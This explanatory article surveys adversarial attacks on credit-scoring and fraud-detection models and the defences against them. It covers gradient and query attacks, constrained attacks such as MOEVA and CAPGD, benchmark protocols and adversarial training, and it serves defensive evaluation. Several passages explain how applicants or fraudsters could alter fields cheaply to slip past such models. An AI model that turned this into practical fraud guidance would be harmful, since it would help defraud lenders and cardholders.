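# Defences against adversarial examples in financial models

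## What is an adversarial example in a financial model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the output they want. The best-known examples are in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Banks, lenders and payment firms also use classifiers, but on tabular data such as loan applications and card payments. A borrower creates an adversarial example by nudging up a stated income until the application passes, and a fraudster does so by adjusting a purchase until the card issuer approves it.

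Four kinds of defence recur in the research. Adversarial training adds records altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Voting combines several models in the hope that a change that fools one will not fool the others. Purification uses another model, meant to remove the attacker's change from each record before the classifier scores it. Certified robustness proves that no change within a stated set can alter the decision on a given record.

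### From a record to a decision

A credit or fraud classifier takes the fields of a record (income, amount, account history and so on) as numbers and returns a risk score, usually an estimated probability of default or fraud. The firm chooses a threshold and refuses, blocks or manually investigates any record that scores above it.

The threshold need not be 0.5, and in fraud detection it is often far lower, because a model trained mostly on honest transactions gives low scores to nearly everything. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), a study from Sony, shows the effect of lowering the threshold on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications. At the default threshold, the model caught only 38.1% of the risky applications in the validation data. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 raised this to 95.2%, but precision, the share of flagged applications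 that really were risky, fell from 66.6% to 42.6%.

An attacker just needs to move the score across that threshold. In one of the Sony cases, the attack changed only the category recorded for the applicant's checking account. The score dropped from 0.275 to 0.127, and the refusal became an acceptance.

That is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data on which the firm trains the model, so that the model itself comes out wrong. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, also uses the stage at which an attack happens as one of its main ways of classifying attacks. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a poisoning experiment in which Kure and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in an insurance-claims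 dataset, and the share of fraud the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Poisoning requires some way into the training data, whereas evasion, which the four defences above address, may require no more than an application form.

### A worked example

Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, is simple enough to attack by hand. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score z. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability.

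Suppose a lender standardises income and debt ratio by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation above average. Higher income lowers the default score z (weight −1.2), and a higher debt ratio raises it (weight +0.8). The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is 0.5 or more, which is equivalent to a z of 0 or more. An applicant with slightly below-average income and a slightly above-average debt ratio applies twice, the second time with income 0.1 higher and debt ratio 0.1 lower.

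| | Weight | Original value | Adds to z | Altered value | Adds to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.24 | −0.1 | +0.12 |
| Debt ratio | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.16 | +0.1 | +0.08 |
| Constant | | | −0.30 | | −0.30 |
| Score z | | | 0.10 | | −0.10 |
| Probability of default | | | 0.525 | | 0.475 |
| Decision | | | refused | | accepted |

If incomes among the lender's customers had a standard deviation of $40,000, the applicant would have overstated income by $4,000, too little to make anyone reading the form suspicious.

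The attack worked because this applicant was already close to the decision threshold. Changing two features by 0.1 each can lower z by at most 0.2, which is enough to reverse a rejection only if the estimated probability of default is no higher than about 0.55. An applicant with a probability of 0.70 would need to change both features by about 0.42.

With more features the reach grows quickly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the point in a formula: if a linear model has n features with an average weight of size m, and the attacker may move each one by ε, the score can shift by ε × m × n. With 100 features, an average weight of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is a shift of 2, which takes an applicant from a default probability of 0.88 down to 0.5. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow and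 his co-authors argued that plain linear behaviour, summed over many inputs, was enough, and they demonstrated it on logistic regression. Their model confused handwritten 3s and 7s only 1.6% of the time on clean images and 99% of the time on attacked ones. (A borrower rarely controls 100 fields, of course, whereas an attacker with an image file controls every pixel.)

### How large a change counts as small

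The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A norm combines the changes to several features into a single number that can be compared with ε, and two norms are relevant here.

The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the worked example, the applicant moved income by +0.1 and debt ratio by −0.1, so the L∞ size of the change is 0.1 and its L2 size is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.141.

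The choice of norm changes the best attack. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the applicant should move every feature by the full 0.1, because the limit applies to each feature separately. An L2 budget of 0.1 limits the combined change, so the applicant should move income more, because it has the greater weight. The best split is +0.083 on income and −0.055 on debt ratio, which brings z to −0.044. The model still accepts the application, but by a narrower margin. Cartella and colleagues found neither norm satisfactory for fraud, because neither reflects which fields a human investigator is likely to check. They built a weighted norm that penalises changes to those fields more heavily.

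Their complaint exposes a weakness in the idea of a budget. For images, a small ε means that the picture looks the same. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of security classifiers, notes that researchers have rarely examined whether such assumptions hold for tabular data. In a loan record, ε = 0.1 gives the attacker as much freedom over a credit-bureau entry, which the applicant cannot touch, as over stated income, which the applicant types in. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, uses an L∞ budget of 0.1 on scaled features, the same step as in the example above, and calls it a stress test. The test does not measure how difficult or expensive an attack would be.

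### Finding the change: FGSM and PGD

When a model has only two features, it is easy to see which way to change each one. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error changes as each input increases.

Goodfellow and his co-authors called their attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original record, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the record is ∇ₓL. The sign function keeps only the sign of each feature's gradient, +1 or −1, so every feature moves by exactly ε.

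The worked example is one such step. Suppose the applicant will default, so the correct label is 1. The loss is then −log σ(z), and its gradient is −(1 − σ(z)) times the weights. With σ(z) = 0.525, the gradient is −0.475 × (−1.2, +0.8), or (+0.57, −0.38). Its signs are (+1, −1), and multiplying them by ε = 0.1 gives +0.1 on income and −0.1 on debt ratio, which are the changes the applicant made. For logistic regression, no other change within the L∞ budget raises the loss more, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

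Neural networks bend, and the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one a little further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π returns the record to the budget whenever a step leaves it. For L∞, it trims any feature change larger than ε back to ε. With α = 0.04 and ε = 0.10, the applicant's income has moved by 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.12 after three, which the projection trims to 0.10. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM on a linear model, but it usually finds a more damaging example on a neural network.

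In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much a better attack could improve on PGD by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. PGD became the usual benchmark, although this was a conjecture based on image networks. It carried over to tabular data as well. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, counted 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data and found that 13 of them adapt methods first made for images.

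### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which assume the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A borrower doesn't have this access, though a dishonest employee might. Researchers use the white-box case mainly because it is the hardest test.

One way for a black-box attacker, who works from outside the model, to attack it is by querying it. If the lender reveals scores, the attacker can submit the same application with income raised by 0.01, see the probability fall from 0.5250 to 0.5220, and repeat this for each feature to estimate the gradient. If the lender reveals only decisions, the attacker can start from a record the model accepts and move it step by step towards the attacker's real application, making sure the model still accepts it. Both approaches take many queries, and a lender would presumably notice hundreds of near-identical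 applications.

Attackers can instead use transfer, which means training a substitute model on similar data, attacking that model, and submitting the result to the real system. Transfer works to the extent that adversarial examples made for one model also fool another, and they often do. Cartella and colleagues tested it on a fraud system in live use by submitting 44 fraudulent transactions altered with the help of a substitute. The production model gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 (13.6%) automatically, with no human check. The sample was small, Sony kept the system's details confidential, and the team assumed that the attacker holds the training data. The result still matters because tests on deployed financial models are rare.

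### Decision trees have no gradient to follow

Many fraud and credit models are gradient-boosted trees, often built with the library XGBoost, rather than neural networks. In each tree, a record goes through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above the average, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that the model adds up the leaf values from all its trees and passes the sum through the same logistic function as before.

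The output of a tree-based model is a step function. Raising an applicant's scaled income from −0.2 to −0.1 may not change the score, but raising it to 0.01, just past a split, may make the score drop suddenly. The gradient is undefined at these jumps and zero everywhere else. Where it is zero, FGSM would multiply ε by zero and return the record unchanged.

This does not make tree models robust, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warned. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had already found boosted trees and random forests "extremely susceptible" to evasion on a digit-recognition task. They wrote the search for the nearest record with a different decision as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. This method is slow on large models, so Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh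 (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, replaced it with a greedy search that moves the record from one combination of leaves to a neighbouring one. They reported that it ran up to thousands of times faster. Query attacks also work on trees, since they need only the model's outputs. The German loan model that the Sony team attacked was an XGBoost model.

### Why a defence must face an attack made for it

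An attack may fail because the model is robust or because it is the wrong attack. The Sony team first ran three standard query attacks unmodified from a widely used software library, and none succeeded. The library's code used a threshold of 0.5, so the attacks stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, well short of the real threshold of 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three had a 100% success rate against the same model.

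An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place. Adaptive attacks matter because many defences disrupt the gradients that an attack would follow without removing the model's weakness. Researchers call this failure gradient masking.

The lender from the worked example could do this by accident. Suppose the lender multiplies both weights and the constant by 1,000. Every applicant gets the same decision, because z keeps its sign. But the refused applicant now has z = 100, and a computer rounds the probability to exactly 1. This makes the factor 1 − σ(z) in the gradient zero, so FGSM and PGD both return the record unchanged and the model gets a perfect score on the test. The applicant can still get the loan by adding 0.1 to income and taking 0.1 off the debt ratio. An adaptive attacker notices the problem and follows the gradient of z instead.

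This happens in real evaluations. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marked ballots, found zero gradients in two of its networks and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. It overcame them by changing the loss that the attack maximises.

Gradient masking was once nearly the norm. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partially. Some defences clean the input first. If the cleaning step returns something close to its input, the attacker can run it as normal when computing the output, but treat it as leaving the input unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate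 enough for the attack. For defences that add randomness, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

They also listed checks that anyone can make. White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, since they use more information about the model. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. Allowing larger perturbations should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited ones should raise it to 100%. When a published result fails one of these checks, the most likely explanation is that the attack was faulty.

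By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from major conferences, most of which had faced attacks described as adaptive, and got past all thirteen. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this adaptation cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. They added that the underlying ideas might still have merit, although the defences lacked evidence that they worked.

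More recent results are mixed. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. One held up well against an attack that followed gradients through the compression step, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box and adaptive attacks. Two others, which rebuild more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Adaptive attacks therefore don't break every defence, and surviving one is some evidence of robustness. However, these are all image studies. Any robustness figure for a defended credit or fraud model depends on who designed the attack and whether they knew what defence it faced.

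### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is close to useless as a measure when one class is rare. In the card-payment data that FraudBench uses, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so a model that approves every payment is right 99.83% of the time but stops no fraud.

A useful model might catch 136 of the 170 frauds (80%) and wrongly flag 1% of the honest payments, about 998 of them. Its accuracy would be 98.97%, lower than if it flagged nothing. If an attacker then disguised all 136 frauds it had caught, detection would fall from 80% to zero, but accuracy would fall only to 98.83%, so anyone monitoring accuracy alone would miss the attack.

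Two other measures, ROC AUC and PR-AUC, summarise how well the scores rank cases across all thresholds. ROC AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of fraud caught against the share of honest payments wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a random fraudulent payment scores higher than a random honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of fraud caught. Guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of fraud in the data, here 0.0017.

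PR-AUC is more informative than ROC AUC when fraud is rare, as the useful model shows. At one point on its ROC curve, the model catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. That looks excellent, but 1% of 99,830 honest payments is about 998, so only 136 of the 1,134 payments it flags are fraud, a precision of 12%. This low precision reduces PR-AUC but barely affects ROC AUC.

Zeng and colleagues therefore make PR-AUC the main measure in FraudBench. It can show whether an attack leaves a model's ranking worse than random. On Lending Club loan data, where 20% of the loans went bad, an undefended neural network scored 0.308 on clean records and 0.105 under a PGD-style attack with a budget of 0.1. A random ranking would score about 0.20. The attack could change any field, including fields that borrowers don't control.

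However, PR-AUC does not make up for a weak test. In FraudBench, an XGBoost model has a PR-AUC of 0.774 on the card data under one query attack and 0.002 under another. Part of that gap may come from the attacks' different aims, since the first works within a fixed budget and the second looks for the nearest record that flips the decision. The scores are also unreliable because the benchmark uses a tenth of the card data and tests on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten fraudulent payments in each test set.

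## What can a borrower or fraudster actually change?

The attack that made a Lending Club model rank worse than random could alter every field in the record. Real applicants and card thieves can change much less, and a test that applies their limits can give a very different result. With the same loan data and attack budget, FraudBench counts from about 4 to 2,832 successful attacks, depending on how the test handles the rules for a valid record.

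### Fields within reach

Mutable features are fields the attacker can influence. On a loan application, they include stated income, the loan's purpose, and the amount and term requested. The applicant can't edit a credit-bureau record or the lender's own file on past loans. A card thief chooses what to buy and often which device to use, but the card issuer calculates other fields from the card's history. Researchers usually represent the difference with a mask, a list holding a 1 for each mutable field and a 0 for each immutable one. Multiplying the attack's proposed changes by the mask cancels every change to an immutable field.

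Mutable fields can still take only certain values. Most models store a category as a group of columns, one per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a record that no fraudster could submit, such as one for a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.

In 2021, Cartella and colleagues adapted query attacks from image research to imbalanced fraud and credit data. Even with the right decision threshold, 87% of the values that one attack generated were impossible. They then corrected the record after every change by rounding values in integer fields, raising negative amounts to zero and keeping only the largest column in each one-hot group. Even when they also froze four fields, including age and credit history, the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

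With the researchers' weighted norm, one attack made 214 changes to fields that investigators are likely to check, down from 592, but they had to guess which fields those were. The attack that altered only the checking-account category would probably fail at a bank that holds the account and knows its true status.

### Fields tied together by arithmetic

Some rules link several fields. In a loan record, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the term T in months:

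I = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.43077, so the monthly instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077, or 332.14. If an attack lowers the loan amount to 9,000 but leaves the instalment alone, the record is invalid, because the instalment should now be 298.93. A check that examines one field at a time would still pass it, since both numbers look plausible. But the lender calculates the instalment itself, so this record could never reach the model.

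An altered record is feasible if it obeys all such rules. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules for LCLD, the version of the Lending Club data that robustness benchmarks use. It gives 19 immutable features, 94 limits on the range of a field and 10 relationships between fields, 7 of them non-linear like the instalment formula.

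Some feasible changes are honest. A borrower who is refused a loan of 10,000 can apply for 9,000 instead, and the lender may be sensible to accept. Tests that let the attacker change the amount or term still count this as a successful attack.

### What a change costs

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argued in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that distance is the wrong way to limit an attacker's changes to tabular data. There is no clear way to measure how far an Android phone is from an iPhone, but one can estimate what switching costs the fraudster. They therefore assigned each change a cost and defined the attacker's profit as the gain from a successful attack minus the cost of the changes.

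They used two public financial datasets. IEEE-CIS holds about 600,000 transactions, some of them fraudulent, and Home Credit holds about 300,000 home-loan applications. Some of the prices they used came from darknet markets, and others were illustrative guesses.

| Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Device type in a payment | $0.10 |
| Email domain in a payment | $0.20 |
| Card type in a payment | $20 |
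| Phone details on a loan application | $10 |
| Temporary transfer of a car's ownership | $100 |
| Fake university diploma | $1,000 |
| One round of credit piggybacking | $10,000 |

At these prices, a fraudster who disguises a $200 payment by changing the device and email domain spends $0.30 and keeps $199.70. Getting a different type of card as well would still be profitable for that payment, but would lose money on a $15 one.

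Credit piggybacking means paying someone with a good credit history to share their credit. Kireev and colleagues assumed that each round moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The cost model lets an attacker raise an external credit score at a high price, which is probably more realistic for a well-funded fraud ring than a mask that treats the score as immutable.

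Their attack makes one change at a time and picks whichever lowers the fraud score most per dollar. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, it could disguise nearly all the IEEE-CIS test transactions at an average profit of $125. The home-loan profits of $400,000 to $600,000 per application are harder to believe, because the calculation counts the whole loan as gain and so assumes that borrowers repay nothing. The researchers also avoided fields that depend on each other, so the attack never had to satisfy anything like the instalment formula.

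A perturbation budget in scaled units does not measure any of these costs. Changing the device in a payment costs ten cents, but it moves one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and each change is ten times a budget of 0.1.

### Few attempts and late answers

Counting what each change costs the attacker still leaves out the difficulty of finding changes that work. The attack by Kireev and colleagues needs thousands of queries to the model and uses the exact score returned each time. A card thief has to experiment with real payments on a stolen card, sees only whether each one goes through, and risks having the card blocked after a refusal. Even if a payment is approved, the cardholder or an investigator may report it days later, so the thief finds out late which changes worked, and by then the bank may have retrained its model.

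Lunghi (2025) argued in a doctoral thesis that the common attacks from the research literature don't fit card fraud. They performed poorly in Lunghi's experiments because their designers had assumed a different kind of attacker. Fraud models use totals and averages over past transactions, which the thief can't set directly. Fraud patterns also change over time. Using industry data, Lunghi modelled how little a thief knows about a stolen card and its earlier purchases. In a later book chapter, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) still described it as unclear whether most attacks apply to security applications.

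Fraud models may still be vulnerable. The same project produced *FRAUD-RLA*, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program generates fraudulent transactions and learns from the rewards how to collect as much as possible over time. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) reports that the attack needs less access to the model and to the cardholder's history than earlier attacks did, and was the most effective of those tested. Lunghi's argument therefore applies to borrowed attacks, but much less to attacks designed for card fraud.

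### How constrained attacks find feasible records

An attacker can try to respect the rules by running an ordinary attack and repairing the result afterwards. Simonetto and colleagues tested this on LCLD by running PGD on 4,000 loan applications and passing each altered record to a mathematical solver, which looked for a nearby record that obeyed the rules. Either the solver found nothing within the budget or the repaired record no longer fooled the model.

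Constrained attacks build the rules into the search instead. FENCE, an earlier attack by Chernikova and Oprea on neural networks for security data, changes a field and then recalculates the fields that depend on it. Simonetto and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any dataset once its rules were listed. They therefore turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the record with a loan of 9,000 and an instalment of 332.14, the penalty before scaling is |332.14 − 298.93|, or 33.21.

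They used the penalties in two attacks. C-PGD subtracts them from the loss that PGD tries to increase, so each step favours changes that fool the model without breaking rules. At each step, it also repairs the record to satisfy rules that gradients handle poorly. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid by definition, then mixes and mutates their mutable fields over many generations. It keeps the candidates that do best on three goals: a low risk score, a small change and a low penalty. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it works on tree models too.

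The table gives the percentage of applications for which each attack on a neural network found a valid record, a record that fooled the model, and a record that did both.

| Attack on LCLD | Valid | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| MOEVA | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |

For nearly every application, MOEVA found a feasible record that changed this network's decision. Against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, MOEVA's success rate was 41.51%. Testing the network with PGD alone and discarding the invalid records would have made it look perfectly robust.

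But MOEVA is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) improved the gradient method in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. Their CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls, starts from a random point as well as from the original record, and repairs the record after every step. The repair recalculates any field that a formula determines, so if a step lowers the loan to 9,000, the instalment becomes 298.93 before the next step. Simonetto et al. tested CAPGD on five neural networks trained on LCLD, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The older gradient attack had no effect on any of them. CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, but another's only from 66.4% to 55.5%.

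CAPGD also failed completely on a botnet traffic dataset with 360 rules, although MOEVA had fooled a different neural network on every record of a similar dataset three years earlier. The 2024 study therefore combined them in an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then tries MOEVA where CAPGD fails. CAA was the strongest attack in 17 of 20 settings and up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used the same combination to test a newer type of model.

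### Four ways to run the same test

FraudBench measures how much these choices matter by running one attack under four protocols. Protocol A lets the attack change anything within the budget. Protocol B takes the records from A and removes the infeasible ones. C1 repairs the record after each step of the attack, by recalculating the instalment on LCLD and restoring valid one-hot groups on the two datasets with category rules. C2 adds a mask that prevents immutable fields from changing.

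The main tests use a CAPGD attack with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1, ten steps and three random seeds. The datasets are LCLD, IEEE-CIS, Sparkov (simulated card payments) and the real card-payment data in which 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. FraudBench defines no rules for the last dataset, so A and B give identical results there, with no flips and a fall in PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598. The results for an undefended neural network on the other three were as follows.

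| | LCLD | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, no attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| PR-AUC, A | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| PR-AUC, B | 0.306 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| PR-AUC, C1 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.440 |
| PR-AUC, C2 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Feasible flips, B | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feasible flips, C1 | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Feasible flips, C2 | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

(The flips are averages over the three seeds, so they include decimals.) The loan model looks almost untouched under B. C2 restricts the attacker more, yet the model's ranking is as bad as under the unconstrained attack, and there are over 700 times as many feasible flips as under B. The filter in B mostly measures how rarely an unconstrained attack lands on exactly the right instalment, since nothing steers the attack towards it.

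### Why filtering makes models look safe

The PR-AUC figures for B are inconsistent with FraudBench's description, in which only the feasible altered records are scored. On IEEE-CIS, almost none of the altered records were feasible, which would leave almost nothing to score, yet B's PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as with no attack. On LCLD, 99.8% of the records scored under B are feasible, but the description implies 100%. The most likely explanation is that the code restores the original record whenever the altered one fails the feasibility check.

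That would be a reasonable convention. Simonetto and colleagues did something similar in 2024, when they counted invalid adversarial examples as correctly classified. But it means that B's PR-AUC mostly measures the model's ordinary performance, with only a few attacks included.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), shows the same distortion outside finance. Their tool, AURORA, gives less weight to adversarial examples that are invalid or far from the original, and they tested it on a tree model that detects network intrusions. An unconstrained query attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it used absurd records, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. AURORA's weighting reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. In the worst case, the model scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against unconstrained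 attacks and 13 against constrained ones. Silva and colleagues warn against treating the 73 as a sign of safety. Their constraints don't yet cover relationships between fields, so AURORA would miss a loan instalment that is inconsistent with the other fields in the record.

### Why the mask helps one attacker and stops another

Adding the mask raised the number of feasible flips on LCLD and cut it on IEEE-CIS. FraudBench reports that 73.2% of the LCLD flips under C1 were feasible, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. C2, which adds the mask, produced 2,832, all of them feasible, so the mask barely changed the total. C1 repairs only the instalment, and about a quarter of its flips broke some other rule. Freezing the immutable fields at their original values removed those breaches, and the fields that borrowers control were still enough to flip the decision.

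On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips under C1 and 4.3 under C2. The model there relies on fields that the payment company controls, so freezing them removes most of what the attack was using. FraudBench concludes more generally that robustness depends on how much the mutable fields overlap with the predictive ones.

FraudBench's figure of 4.3 may still understate the risk. To repair a one-hot group, C1 and C2 set the largest column to 1 and the rest to 0. If the columns hold plain 0s and 1s, a budget of 0.1 can at most turn (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1), which the repair turns back into (1, 0), so the attacker could never change a category. The attack by Kireev and colleagues on IEEE-CIS data changed only categories. With $10 to spend, enough for a new device and email domain but not a new card, it succeeded on 45% of the transactions it attacked, averaged over three types of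 model. The two studies prepared the data differently and used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the small budget, along with the mask, probably accounts for part of FraudBench's low count.

### The best model depends on the protocol

CAPGD needs gradients, so FraudBench compares model families with Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. On IEEE-CIS under protocol A, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC at 0.109, followed by a combination of several models at 0.063 and XGBoost at 0.037. The order reversed under B, where XGBoost had 0.548, the combination 0.516 and the neural network 0.432. On LCLD, XGBoost came first under A, but the combination beat it under B by 0.367 to 0.360. XGBoost led under both protocols on Sparkov and on the card-payment data.

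These rankings are weak grounds for a bank to choose a model. Under A, the attacks include records that nobody could submit. Under B, the neural network's scores on the three datasets with rules are all within 0.003 of its scores with no attack, which suggests that B mainly ranks the models by ordinary performance. FraudBench gives no C1 or C2 results for XGBoost on its own. The 41.51% that MOEVA achieved against a random forest shows that feasible attacks on tree models exist, but not whether XGBoost would resist attacks better than a neural network.

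## Does adversarial training protect credit-scoring models?

Adversarial training is the most direct of the four defences. Here it means training a model on altered applications labelled with each loan's actual outcome. Its results in credit scoring vary widely. One network went from detecting none of the bad loans with altered applications to detecting 63% of them, while another stopped detecting bad loans altogether. The best published score probably comes from a flaw in the test.

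### The objective

Mądry and colleagues, whose work made PGD the standard attack, also gave adversarial training its usual formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, f for the model, and δ for a change to the record x within the budget ε. The inner part finds the change that gives the largest loss L on a record with correct label y. E averages this worst-case loss over all records, and training adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

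The attacker can always leave the record unchanged (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss can't be lower than the ordinary loss. If a model performs better on attacked records than on clean ones, the attack is faulty.

The lender from the earlier example illustrates one round of adversarial training. Its model has weights of −1.2 on income and +0.8 on debt ratio, and a constant of −0.30. Suppose the applicant with income −0.2 and debt ratio +0.2 once got a loan and defaulted, so the correct label is 1. The round starts with an attack on the current model with ε = 0.1. As before, the attack moves the record to (−0.1, +0.1) and lowers the default probability from 0.525 to 0.475. This raises the loss from 0.644 to 0.744.

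The second step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the altered record. For logistic regression, the gradient with respect to the weights is (σ(z) − y) times the record, which is −0.525 × (−0.1, +0.1), or (+0.0525, −0.0525). The gradient with respect to the constant is −0.525. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become −1.226 and +0.826 and the constant becomes −0.0375. The model now gives the altered record a default probability of 0.542, so the lender refuses it.

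In practice, training averages this update over a batch of records, including repaid loans, which bring the constant back down. The next round alters the records again using the new weights, because the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

Over many rounds, adversarial training favours smaller weights in a linear model, because the attack can shift z by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.2 here. If a mask lets the attacker change only income, the maximum shift is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, and only the income weight contributes to it. Training then favours relying less on stated income and more on fields the applicant can't change, roughly as an experienced loan officer would.

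### Shortcuts and a variant

A faster method is to attack the original model once, mix a fixed share of the altered records into the training data and train as usual. This avoids most of the computation in the full method, where PGD with ten steps needs ten extra gradient calculations for every update. But the altered records target only the original model's weaknesses. If retraining makes the model rely less on income and more on the loan's purpose, no records in the training data test the new weakness.

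TRADES, a method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), keeps the inner attack but changes what it maximises:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x; θ), f(x + δ; θ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean record. The second measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the record changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. The number β sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy. For the applicant above, the clean loss is 0.644 and the divergence between 0.525 and 0.475 is about 0.005, so β = 6 gives a total of about 0.674.

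The stability term doesn't use the label, so a lender could apply it to loans that are still running, whose outcome is still unknown. The term also penalises any change in the model's output in either direction, including a higher default score for an altered record.

### An early attempt with loan grades

In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018) described their work as the first study of attacks and defences for deep learning in financial services. They used 421,095 loan applications made to Lending Club in 2015. The platform graded each application from A to G, and moving up one grade could cut the interest rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. The platform's own model was secret, so the researchers trained a neural network that predicted the grade with 94.46% accuracy.

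An average change of 1.3% per feature caused the model to misclassify 95% of inputs. The researchers also designed the Max Salience Attack, which does not require access to gradients. It raises or lowers each feature in turn by a set percentage to find the one that changes the most grades, then alters only that feature, or the best two. The most effective single feature was the ratio of loan to income, which an applicant could shift by rounding either number.

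Their defence trained against five attacks (FGSM, PGD, a method that targets the most influential features, and the one- and two-feature versions of their own) as well as on clean data. They had noticed that a network trained on one kind of attack remained open to others. So they trained a series of networks and, before each one, gave more weight to the kinds of data on which the earlier networks had done badly:

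weight of type i ∝ exp(η × total past loss on type i)

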